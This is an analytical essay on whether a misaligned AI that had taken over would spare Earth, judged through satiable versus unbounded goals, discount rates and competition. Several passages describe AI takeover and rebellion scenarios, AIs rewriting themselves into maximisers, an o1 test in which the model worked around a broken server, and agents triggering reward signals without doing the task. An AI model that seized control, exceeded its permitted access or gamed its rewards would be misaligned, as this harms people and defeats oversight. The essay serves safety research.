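# Time preference and satiation in how much a misaligned AI would value Earth's resources

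## The question and the background it needs

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence that pursues goals its developers did not intend. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long argued over what such a system would do with the Earth and its people if it escaped human control and took power. Part of that argument is about resources. An AI with plans on a cosmic scale could use the matter and energy of billions of galaxies, and the Earth is a tiny fraction of that supply. On the face of it, such an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone and taking everything else.

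But the expansion has to start somewhere, and almost every factory, power station and data centre is on Earth. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would start here. The most straightforward way to get them would be to extract Earth's resources first, which would leave the planet uninhabitable. So even if Earth is a negligible part of what the AI eventually holds, it may matter a good deal to how soon the AI gets the rest. How much it matters to a particular AI depends on how many resources that AI wants and how impatient it is. Rivals can also force a patient AI to hurry.

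Sparing Earth means leaving it habitable and its people alive while the AI expands elsewhere. An AI could also do less, by ruining the planet but keeping people in shelters, or by scanning their brains and running them as software ("uploads"). In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research ranks these options by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving Earth requires the most, keeping people alive without a living planet requires less, and uploads require the least.

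### What the scenario assumes

The puzzle arises only if AI has already taken over. Greenblatt counts something as a takeover only if AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilization, go egregiously against their developer's intentions, are not controlled by any other group of humans, and do not get that power through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. Whether this could happen is a separate dispute. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists it among the questions the book does not settle. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that people would passively let explosive industrial growth kill them as a side effect. He expects them to resist desperately, after which either they stop the AI early or it exterminates them to remove the threat.

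Assuming a complete AI victory narrows the subject to deaths that are a by-product of industry. Greenblatt also takes seriously the possibilities that an AI might kill people to win or hold power, or because it actively wants to kill or remake them, but neither has much to do with Earth's value as a resource.

One awkward case falls in between. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, and that taking those people apart might be easier than guarding against this. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, replied that a very powerful AI would need only a negligible share of its resources to stay safe from humans. That seems right for an AI that holds effectively all power, but much less obviously right for one that is only slightly ahead.

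The other premise is that the AI can build industry that copies itself. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) observe that an acorn is in essence a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns, and they assume that engineers can eventually do whatever nature already does. They work out how a civilization with self-copying machines could settle the distant universe using only known physics.

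Their plan centres on a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. They would build it from Mercury. A modest array of solar panels on the planet's surface would power machines that throw rock into space, where other machines would turn it into collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury to lift more rock. On their assumptions, this process would dismantle the planet in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. A few hours of the swarm's power would then be enough to launch small probes toward every galaxy they could reach, which is about four billion galaxies if the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light.

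That figure depends on when the probes leave. The reachable universe is the region that probes leaving now could ever get to, and it is shrinking because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of range for a probe that leaves later.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan leaves Earth intact, which suggests that a swarm does not need Earth's mass. But a swarm that caught all the sunlight would freeze the planet, as Soares notes, unless the AI left a gap for it. The first machines sent to Mercury would also have to be built on Earth, and Christiano thinks very rapid industrial growth here would wreck the climate well before anyone finished a swarm. He considers this both more likely and more important than the loss of sunlight.

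### Four borrowed ideas

Most of the argument runs on notions from economics and decision theory, none of them difficult.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that follows one picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probability. Saying that an AI "wants" galaxies means only that it chooses in this way, not that it has feelings. Yudkowsky's example is the chess program Stockfish, which competes for every pawn without anything like passion. Actual AI systems may choose much less consistently. Christiano suspects that most minds lack simple and coherent preferences, and Levin observes that when present-day AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona rather than weighed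 galaxies against lives. The utility function is best treated as a modelling device for asking what Earth would be worth to a given kind of AI. It is little help in predicting which kind people will build.

*Marginal value* is what one more unit of something adds to what an agent already has. A diver whose air supply fails will fight for the next breath, but the same person on land does not stockpile oxygen. For some goals, as with air, further resources add little or nothing past a certain amount, while other goals can always use more. This difference also affects how much an agent devotes to things it values only slightly. A commenter on the forum version of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents. Unless the appeal of yet another peach wears off, the shopper buys only peaches, rather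 than devoting one per cent of the pantry to apples.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up. An AI that left Earth alone would give up whatever else it could have done with the planet. Unused asteroids don't change this, because, as Soares points out, the AI can harvest both, which people often miss when they ask why it would bother with Earth. For an AI that cares nothing for life, the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy needed to collect it, however large the Sun is. The book's website gives the example of humans, who already have plenty of land but still cut into the forests where chimpanzees live, because they can take new land without giving up the old.

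*Exponential growth* is growth in proportion to size, so the doubling time stays the same however large the thing becomes. Physical output now takes a few decades to double, and it cannot grow much faster largely because workers cannot be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if robots could do every job, including making more robots. Using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, he finds that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, he notes, a two-year head start means four times the production.

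A lead of that kind is temporary. While two economies double at the same pace, the one that started later stays smaller by the same factor. Once both reach a common ceiling, such as the total output of the Sun, the later one catches up in size, having lost only the time in between and anything that became unreachable during it. Whether those months or years matter depends on the agent's values and its competitors.

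### Two ways of paying for Earth

Suppose a mining company holds claims across a whole continent, and someone asks it to give up one small plot. That plot contains the company's only working factory, which makes all the diggers, trucks and drills the company needs to work its other claims. If the company gives up the plot, it has to start production somewhere else before it can expand at full speed.

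An AI that spares Earth would lose something in two ways. The *share cost* is the fraction of its eventual total resources that it gives up by not using the planet. The *delay cost* is what it loses, by its own values, because its expansion starts or grows later than it could have. The delay arises because Earth's matter, energy and existing industry offer a *head start* in the form of faster early growth, and the AI would have to forgo at least some of it to keep the planet habitable.

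The board's response to the request depends on how long the owners can wait and how much income they want, which a map of the claims does not show. Patient owners with no competitor can wait for a new factory, but owners with a loan due next spring or a rival staking the same ground cannot. If the owners only ever wanted a modest income, which a handful of the claims would provide, they have little interest in the rest of the continent, although they may still want that income soon. Similarly, how much an AI wants does not determine how soon it wants it, or vice versa.

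The comparison is too simple in one respect. The company either keeps its plot or loses it, whereas an AI could use Earth's industry to a greater or lesser degree. It could run that industry hard enough to get machines into space while keeping the oceans liquid. The length of the delay would depend on how much care the AI takes and how much of the Earth it means to preserve.

Because the reachable universe shrinks, an AI that sets out late loses some galaxies as well as some time. Those galaxies count as part of the loss from delay, because the AI would lose them even if the Earth's own matter were worthless.

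### How the debate took shape

The question starts from Yudkowsky's old line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." In a 2023 post, Soares defended this claim against people who expected an indifferent AI to leave humanity alone. Most of the post concerns energy that the AI could simply take, but it also includes an early version of the argument about time. Burning the biosphere for fuel might speed up an AI's thinking, its designs or its probes, and a faster start would let it reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carried them out of reach.

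Christiano objected that nobody had put numbers on any of this. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, with far more of that gain coming from avoiding the slowdown of keeping Earth livable than from the energy in living things. He argued that even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly even odds of involving billions of deaths. Among the likelier causes, he named conflict between AIs, in which a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share, and AIs with high discount rates, which value later goods less and so dislike waiting. Soares answered that the post had only been about an AI that did not care at all. He also doubted that AIs would have drawn-out fights over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage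 quickly.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky 2024) responds to technology enthusiasts who held that the size of the solar system would keep Earth safe. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap in the swarm for it would sacrifice very little energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of his wealth, and Arnault still wouldn't send it. Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, but Yudkowsky's claim survives the objection because Arnault gives to causes he cares about.

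Greenblatt's 2025 notes drew attention to the question of time. Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would mainly slow an AI's industrial growth, probably by less than a month, so a very small motive could be enough to save them. He adds that it would not be enough in some circumstances, such as when an AI is in effect impatient, or when several AIs are in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow. A comment on another forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, raises the same worry about impatience, since an AI that discounts the future at all might put completing its goals quickly ahead of a slight concern for human survival.

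None of these writers thinks that needing few resources to preserve Earth is in itself a reason for an AI to do it. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but still expects that everyone would die if AIs with effectively all power had neither a wish of their own nor an outside incentive to keep people alive. The amount of resources needed determines how strong such a motive would have to be.

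## How much an AI could want: satiable and unbounded goals

How strong a motive the AI would need to spare Earth depends on how much it could still gain from having more resources. Let R be everything the AI will ever own, in some common unit such as energy, and let u be the value it gets from owning R. Suppose for now that sparing Earth takes no extra time, so the AI gives up only Earth's share of the resources.

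### Four ways to value resources

In the simplest case u = R, and twice as many resources are always twice as good. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can turn any matter or energy into paperclips at a fixed rate, values resources this way. If it gives up some fraction of its resources, it loses the same fraction of value.

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with a linear goal and a single star would lose that fraction by letting that light reach Earth. An AI that went on to other stars would lose a far smaller fraction. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach about four billion galaxies, and if each holds a hundred billion stars, Earth's sunlight is roughly one part in 10³⁰ of the total. The examples below use the one-star figure because it is a high estimate of the loss.

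Many goals level off instead. A standard formula for this is u = 1 − exp(−R/s), where s sets the scale of the AI's appetite. With R = s, the AI has about 63% of the maximum possible value, and with R = 10s it has 99.995%. One more unit is worth exp(−R/s)/s, so giving up a small fraction f of the total loses the AI about f × (R/s) × exp(−R/s). With R = 10s, this loss is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2 parts in ten trillion. The linear AI loses about 2,000 times as much.

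With a hard cap, u = min(R, s), value rises in proportion to resources until they reach s, and then stays constant. If the AI holds ten times s, losing Earth's sunlight doesn't reduce this value at all, and neither would losing most of its other resources. But this holds only if the AI can reach the cap. An AI whose goal was capped at ten billion galaxies would still want every galaxy in range if there were only four billion. Similarly, if s is a hundred times R, the smooth curve is so nearly straight that the loss is within one per cent of the linear figure. Knowing that a goal is satiable is therefore of little use until we know how s compares with the resources available.

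An AI could also have several goals at once. Suppose a saturating goal has 99% of the weight in its values and a linear goal has 1%, with each goal scaled so that the most it can contribute is its weight. The AI will put resources into the saturating goal until the next unit would add more value in the linear one, and then put the rest into the linear goal. If R = 10s, the saturating goal gets about 70% of the resources, but if R = 1,000s, the linear goal gets about 99% of them despite having only 1% of the weight.

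Earth's sunlight never becomes worthless in this mixture, because spare resources always have a linear use. An AI that gives up the sunlight loses 4.5 parts in a trillion, or 1% of what a purely linear AI would lose. That is still about twenty times the loss for the purely saturating AI with R = 10s.

### What a gap in the swarm costs

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, requires only that these numbers be positive, however small. An AI that gains nothing from Earth's survival has no reason to give up even a small amount of resources for it. Trade is unlikely to supply a reason. People could offer to work in exchange for their sunlight, but the AI could probably produce more of what it values by using the same light itself.

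This refutes the claim that Earth is safe because the solar system is big. It does not settle whether an AI would have some motive for sparing Earth, and it applies only if the AI would give something up by sparing it. An AI with a hard-capped goal and plenty to spare would give up nothing, so the comparison fails in that case. Yudkowsky recognises that the argument assumes that at least one superintelligence wants enough to use all the sunlight, rather than every one of them stopping at a few gigawatts.

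The figure of 4.5 in ten billion also assumes that the AI can leave a gap exactly the size of Earth that follows the planet around the Sun. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, works out how a swarm at Mercury's distance could do this. If each collector moves aside whenever it would cross the line between the Sun and Earth, the swarm loses about 5 parts in ten billion of its area. The collectors would need sensors and thrusters, which add mass and construction time.

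Alternatively, the AI could use plain mirrors and leave empty the whole band that the Sun–Earth line sweeps over a year. Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide as seen from the Sun, and a band of that width around the middle of a sphere covers about 4 parts in 100,000 of its surface. This design gives up nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight as dodging. Drescher notes that either design needs upkeep, because collectors that fail and drift would gradually block Earth's light.

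Drescher treats the Sun as a point in both estimates. Seen from Earth, it is a disc half a degree across, and a collector in front of any part of it dims the planet a little. An empty band wide enough to let through all of Earth's normal light would cover about 0.7% of the sphere, although more collectors farther out could recover most of the light that missed the planet. The share of sunlight lost is still below 1%, but it depends much more on engineering than the Arnault comparison suggests.

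For an AI with R = 10s and a single star, Drescher's two designs give these losses, as a fraction of the value of owning everything:

| How the AI values resources | Gap the size of Earth | Empty band |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 4.5 in ten billion | 4 in 100,000 |
| Saturating: 1 − exp(−R/s) | 2 in ten trillion | 2 in 100 million |
| Hard-capped: min(R, s) | nothing | nothing |
| Mixture: 99% saturating, 1% linear | 4.5 in a trillion | 4 in ten million |

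Keeping people alive without the planet would take much less energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs around 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight Earth absorbs, by Drescher's figure. Shelters would need more than this to grow food and recycle air, but they could be very inefficient and still use far less energy than the planet absorbs.

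### Would a satisfied AI stay satisfied?

The lower rows of the table assume that the AI keeps its satiable goal and pursues it in a limited way. There are several reasons to doubt this.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Mercury plan, considers a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected value clears some threshold. It could work out a good plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser, which always takes the best available option, and leave the planning to that. A maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's own measure, so becoming one also clears the threshold, and it may be the easiest option for software that can edit its own code.

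A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser in advance. Sally, who is content with an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. Losing the toss brings eight paperclips, and winning it brings an offer of nine, which Sally can turn down to get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, making the expected prize 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and get ten, making the expected prize nine.

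I think the best reply is that all this tells against a decision rule and leaves the value curves above untouched.

Another commenter on the post compared two agents that both sound content with nine paperclips. An agent that wants the *average* number of paperclips to reach nine would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. An agent with a hard-capped goal, which counts every paperclip past the ninth as worthless, would refuse the gamble and make nine. This second agent is already a maximiser, and it has no reason to build a maximiser with an uncapped goal, because that one might gamble the nine away. Armstrong agreed in the discussion that agents with bounded values are already maximisers.

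Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer fails this test because it may approve of building a maximiser as well as another satisficer. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue that an agent with the smoothly saturating curve seems to pass. Such an agent maximises expected value, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it poorer. If it dislikes each of a set of independent bets, it also dislikes the whole set, whereas many cautious agents refuse a favourable bet once but would accept a long run of such bets.

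A hard-capped AI poses a different problem because it doesn't care what happens to resources beyond its cap. It may build machines to gather what it needs, and if those machines carry on afterwards and consume Earth, it loses nothing it values. If sparing Earth would also lose it nothing, it has no reason to take the planet, but it has no reason to shut down the machines either.

Yudkowsky's other argument is that one unbounded goal among many is enough to make an AI want to enclose the Sun. Training might produce an AI with a hundred different values, and at least one of them probably covers enough of the world that the AI can always do slightly better by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. Yudkowsky also thinks that values covering the whole world are simpler, and so more likely to arise, than values with built-in limits on space, time and effort.

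The mixture example supports half of this argument. A minor unbounded goal does get most of the spare resources, but because its weight is small, the AI loses little by giving them up. If the unbounded goal carries a millionth of the total weight, letting Earth keep its sunlight would lower the AI's total value by 4.5 parts in ten quadrillion, and any opposing preference worth more than that would outweigh the loss. Whether an AI would have such a preference is a separate question. Thornley and MacAskill judge the saturating formula only slightly more complex than the linear one, though they admit that they are using an intuitive sense of "simple" and that nobody can yet predict which goals training will favour.

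Even an AI that has everything it wants can use more resources to make sure of it. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on AI alignment, imagines an AI that gets a value of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no value, but the AI prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it would paint cars across the galaxy if that raised the chance slightly. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes an AI that wants only 32 paperclips and uses its spare resources to check repeatedly that it has made them. He adds that an AI that cared only about one small region of space could still harvest the rest of the cosmos to defend that region and compute better ways of using it. Once self-copying probes exist, this expansion requires little more than building and launching one of them.

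This argument refutes the "nothing" in the table. Suppose that each extra block of resources of size d divides the remaining chance of failure by about 2.7. The chance of success is then 1 − exp(−R/d), which is the saturating formula with d in place of s. So a hard-capped AI that takes the risk of failure into account behaves like a smoothly saturating one, and with R = 10d it values Earth's sunlight at 2 parts in ten trillion.

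That is a very small amount, and Bostrom's AI keeps testing its paperclips only as long as no other action has a higher expected value. When returns fall this steeply, almost any other concern would take priority. An AI concerned about its security might even show restraint. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of trying to take over the world, since an attempt would arouse opposition and could fail. But this is little reassurance once an AI has already won, because the remaining threat is that people might build a rival, and that has little to do with how much sunlight they receive.

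*Mild optimization* also describes a design meant to avoid this kind of overreach. A *quantilizer* picks at random from, say, the best 1% of outcomes it could expect, instead of pushing for the very best. Unlike a satisficer, it is not indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximiser. Even so, the article describes stable mildness as an unsolved problem.

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that developers will not settle for undemanding AIs. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His evidence is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found the target server broken, worked out how to restart it and got the answer anyway. That is good evidence that training produces persistence at a task, but not that it produces an unlimited desire for resources.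 Thornley and MacAskill point out that people are mostly risk-averse about money and still do useful work for pay. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if many AIs get a chance to take power, because the ones that want the most are the most likely to try and only one has to succeed.

### Building AIs that are cheap to satisfy

If appetite varies this much between possible AIs, developers might try to choose it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed this as a fallback in case nobody could make AIs robustly safe. The paper concerns AIs that might defeat humanity but cannot be sure of it. Whether such an AI attacks depends on how much value it expects from cooperating, compared with winning or losing a fight. Shulman suggested building AIs that people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the difference in value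 between cooperating and winning.

Thornley and MacAskill give a numerical example. If an AI has a linear goal and a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it prefer a deal to rebellion. If the same AI instead has the saturating curve with s = $100, and thinks it has a 51% chance of actually receiving what people promise, an offer of about $394 is enough. That is roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. With s = $1 million, the offer rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be good value for superhuman work.

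The deal fails if the AI is nearly certain of winning, because then no human promise can be more reliable than rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and see the main benefit in deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could help align later ones. Once an AI has taken over, no deal is possible, and a low s helps only because the AI would lose little by giving up Earth.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) develops a version of this idea for AIs that want something like a high score from a grader. Developers could grant the score unless they catch the AI undermining their control. But if an AI's motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, the ambitious ones will guide its behavior once the others are satisfied. The easily satisfied motives still restrain the AI somewhat, because it would lose the score if caught, but this restraint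 also disappears after a takeover.

An AI whose wants are limited may still satisfy them in unintended ways. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies learning agents whose reward comes from relieving an artificial drive, somewhat like hunger. The total relief an agent can collect in an episode is capped at the drive's starting level. On more than one task, agents still learned to trigger the satisfaction signal without doing the job it was supposed to reward.

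The evidence on how much current models want comes from small hypothetical gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and measured what certain payment they found equally attractive. An agent with a saturating utility curve should accept noticeably less than the gamble's average of 10 tokens. For OpenAI's full-size models, the equivalent payment rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the study counts as full risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models in being more risk-averse. In many cases the models seemed to treat the amount of a good as its value, which corresponds to a linear utility curve. But the study did not try to separate dislike of risk from having little use for more, and preferences over 20 tokens are weak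 evidence about preferences over galaxies.

Developers can shift these preferences through training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of an agent with the saturating curve, again with s = $100, and trained four open models to behave as if they were always given the description. They then changed the test's format, for example by placing the decision within a longer task or replacing percentages with words like "likely". The best versions of the two Qwen models trained this way made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original test. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

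Earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over, imperfectly, to hypothetical questions about astronomical stakes. Thornley and MacAskill concede that a gamble over $100,000 is very different from a real chance at world domination, and that nobody can safely train on the latter. Dhoot and colleagues also found that, as a side effect of the training, all four models more strongly preferred rewards that come sooner.

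## How soon an AI could want it: time preference and what resembles it

An AI could want very few resources and still want them right away. The value curves above show how much an AI values a given amount of resources, but they don't account for when it gets them.

*Time preference* means valuing the same good less merely because it comes later. Someone who would rather have a coat in November than in March isn't showing time preference, because the coat is more useful in winter.

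### Constant and declining discount rates

Economists describe time preference with a discount function D(t), the weight an agent gives today to something that arrives t years from now. In *exponential discounting*, D(t) = exp(−ρt), where ρ is the annual discount rate. The weight falls by the same proportion every year, so it has a fixed half-life of about 0.693/ρ years. It halves in about seven years at a rate of 10%, about 69 years at 1%, and almost 700 years at 0.1%.

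In *hyperbolic discounting*, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt). D halves after 1/k years, halves again after another 2/k, and again after another 4/k. The discount rate at time t is k/(1 + kt), which falls as t grows. If k is 10% a year, the agent discounts the coming year at about 10%, a year one decade away at 5%, and a year nine decades away at 1%.

The economist Paul Samuelson first built discounting into utility theory in 1937, according to *LLM economicus?* (2024), but economists were already arguing about whether to discount at all. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Without discounting, the total enjoyment in an endless future is usually infinite whatever people do, so plans are hard to compare. Ramsey instead measured how far each moment falls short of the best attainable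 level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and chose the plan with the smallest total shortfall. On his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300.

Ramsey also separated the discount rate for enjoyment from the discount rate for money. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should be equally pleased with an extra £100 now or an extra £105 in a year, however patient they are, because they can swap either for the other. For an AI, the return comes from industry instead of lending. A factory today can build more factories, so even a perfectly patient AI would rather have one today than next year.

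A theorem by Koopmans seems to show that some impatience is unavoidable. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) proves that a few simple postulates about how an agent values an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans. A later summary in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, says that no utility function covering every path of consumption can treat all periods alike and also satisfy the other postulates.

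This theorem does little to limit how patient an AI could be. Its postulates allow any positive discount rate, however small, so an AI could satisfy them and still be extremely patient. The theorem also does not apply to an AI that plans over a finite future, or to one that compares plans as Ramsey did, without assigning a number to every endless path.

### Other reasons to hurry

Many agents hurry without having any time preference. *Against Discount Rates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discount rate in an agent's pure preferences from a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from inflation, from other investments the agent could make, or from catastrophes that might destroy its resources. Asking what would make an agent stop hurrying helps to tell the two apart.

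If an AI has a constant chance h per year of losing everything, it survives t years with probability exp(−ht), so it will weigh later goods exactly as an exponential discounter with rate h would. But it would stop hurrying if it could remove the danger, perhaps by building defences or spreading to several stars, whereas an AI with pure time preference would keep hurrying however safe it was. Ramsey thought that wars and earthquakes were the most serious thing his theory left out. He did not think a very low interest rate could account for them, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest.

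Risk can also make an agent with no time preference look like a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the AI doesn't know h, and its beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The average of exp(−ht) over those beliefs is exactly 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic curve. The curve flattens because surviving for a long time would be evidence that the danger was low all along.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes temporal preference from the *time horizon*, the moment at which an agent assesses the results of its choices. An AI with a fixed deadline might want as much industrial output as possible on the last day of 2100 and care about nothing afterwards. If its industry is still doubling every year by then, starting a month late would leave it with about 6% less output on that day. The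 same AI might look very patient until then. Ramsey found that a person with a fixed but long life ahead should save at first and spend the money down later, which he called "splashing".

An AI that waits gets fewer resources, because galaxies pass out of reach and stars burn their fuel. It doesn't value what remains any less, so if someone could guarantee it the same galaxies a century later, it would lose nothing by accepting.

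Competition may also make a patient AI rush, because a rival will take whatever the AI leaves. The AI could slow down if the two could make and enforce an agreement.

These distinctions explain why Greenblatt, in the notes for Redwood Research, writes of an AI that is "effectively 'impatient'". Several different preferences could make an AI act as if it had a high discount rate without being impatient in the ordinary sense. The AI with a deadline in 2100 is one example, and an AI that cares only about something that exists now, such as the approval of one particular grader, would be another. Greenblatt lists an industrial race between AIs separately because their situation, rather than their preferences, would make them hurry.

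His threshold for effective impatience is so low that a person at that threshold would seem almost inhumanly patient. The AI counts as impatient if, by its own values, it loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. For an exponential discounter, losing one part in a million per month is a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, or a half-life of about 58,000 years.

### Which clock counts

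A discount rate of 1% a year is ambiguous for a mind that doesn't run at human speed. Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person. If it discounts by calendar time, the value it places on a future reward halves with every 69 years of delay. If it discounts by the time it experiences, that value halves with every 25 calendar days or so, because it experiences about 69 years in that time.

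Forum users have argued about which of these to expect. One view is that a superintelligence able to do a century's thinking in a day would care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. A commenter rejected this and suggested that a machine's natural discount rate depends on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict the world better than chance. Neither need change when the machine thinks faster. The original poster denied having assumed otherwise and was inclined to agree, but thought it would be hard to show that this must always hold.

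In another discussion, a commenter used cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope of reviving them, to defend discounting by the time the AI itself experiences. Someone frozen for a thousand years experiences no time, so on this view those years call for no discount. One reply was that people do seem to discount by calendar time, which would explain why so few of them care about being revived. Another was that a civilization might not survive a million years of waiting, even if the frozen person experiences none of it. This second reply concerns risk, which a further commenter objected should go into the probabilities instead of the discount rate.

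If an AI did discount the future by the time it experiences, it might be able to wait with little loss. It could switch most of itself off and leave simple controllers to run the factories, so it would experience very little of a month's delay to spare the Earth. An AI that discounted by calendar time would gain nothing from this.

A similar practical problem already arises in research on AI agents that bargain for companies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes an agent's patience per round of offers, which the researchers set in the prompt, from the company's patience over real time. The agents finish a round in seconds, while the pace of business depends on things like human review and approval. An agent could therefore treat each extra round as a large loss when the delay makes almost no difference to the company.

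A parallel dispute in ethics concerns whether a pain that feels longer is worse than one that lasts longer. *The subject in subjective time* argues that felt duration is the right measure for adding up wellbeing, while *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience* argues that confidence in that measure is unwarranted. Both are about how much experience there is, but an AI could measure experience by felt time and still give later experience its full weight.

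An AI's thinking speed does not by itself determine its discount rate, because its goal also specifies whether it discounts by calendar time or by its own thinking time. Training may not reveal which one a model uses, because both lead to the same choices as long as the model always runs at the same speed.

### Would impatience last?

Hyperbolic discounters tend to break their own plans. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks language models a standard question about time preference, whether they would rather have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 a day, the $100 is worth $14.29 today and the $110 is worth $15.28, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, however, $110 the next day is worth only $91.67 to it, so it takes the $100 immediately. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice this way, because one extra day reduces value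 by the same proportion whether it falls tomorrow or next month.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proposed that an agent of this kind should choose the best plan among those it will later be willing to carry out. An AI that foresees its preferences reversing may have the more direct option of rewriting itself so that later versions keep its current ranking.

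This is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI would keep breaking its plans indefinitely, but it gives little reason to expect patience when Earth's fate is decided. After the rewrite, the AI still ranks outcomes as it does today, with the same impatience. If k was 10% a year, its discount rate is still about 10% in the first year and falls to 1% only after ninety years. The AI would bear the loss from sparing Earth at the start of its expansion, when its discount rate is highest.

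An exponential discounter has no comparable reason to change. As one forum commenter pointed out, an AI that cares about results now won't make itself more patient, because it would then not get them. Ramsey assumed a constant rate for a similar reason. If people discounted the first fifty years more heavily than later ones, those alive in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, and those alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one. But a constant rate of 50% a year is as stable as one of 0.0012%, so consistency doesn't favour low rates over high ones.

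Other forms of hurry can be stable too. An AI with a fixed calendar deadline has no reason to move it. But an AI that always cares only about the next twelve months conflicts with its later self, which will care about months it now ignores. The patient AI that is unsure how dangerous the world is has no such conflict, despite its hyperbolic curve. If it survives to day 30, it lowers its estimate of the danger by just enough to keep to its original plan.

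Even if impatient agents don't change, patient ones may come to own everything. Ramsey considered families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Those with a discount rate below the interest rate save, while those with a higher rate run down their capital and borrow. Eventually society splits into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

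One forum user accepted that agents with low discount rates would shape almost the whole future, so he or she wanted developers to build AIs with high discount rates. The user argued that such AIs would have little interest in investing and would respond better to market incentives. Another user replied that machines would soon hold all the wealth and leave people nothing to bargain with, so it would be better to give the machines the right goals from the start.

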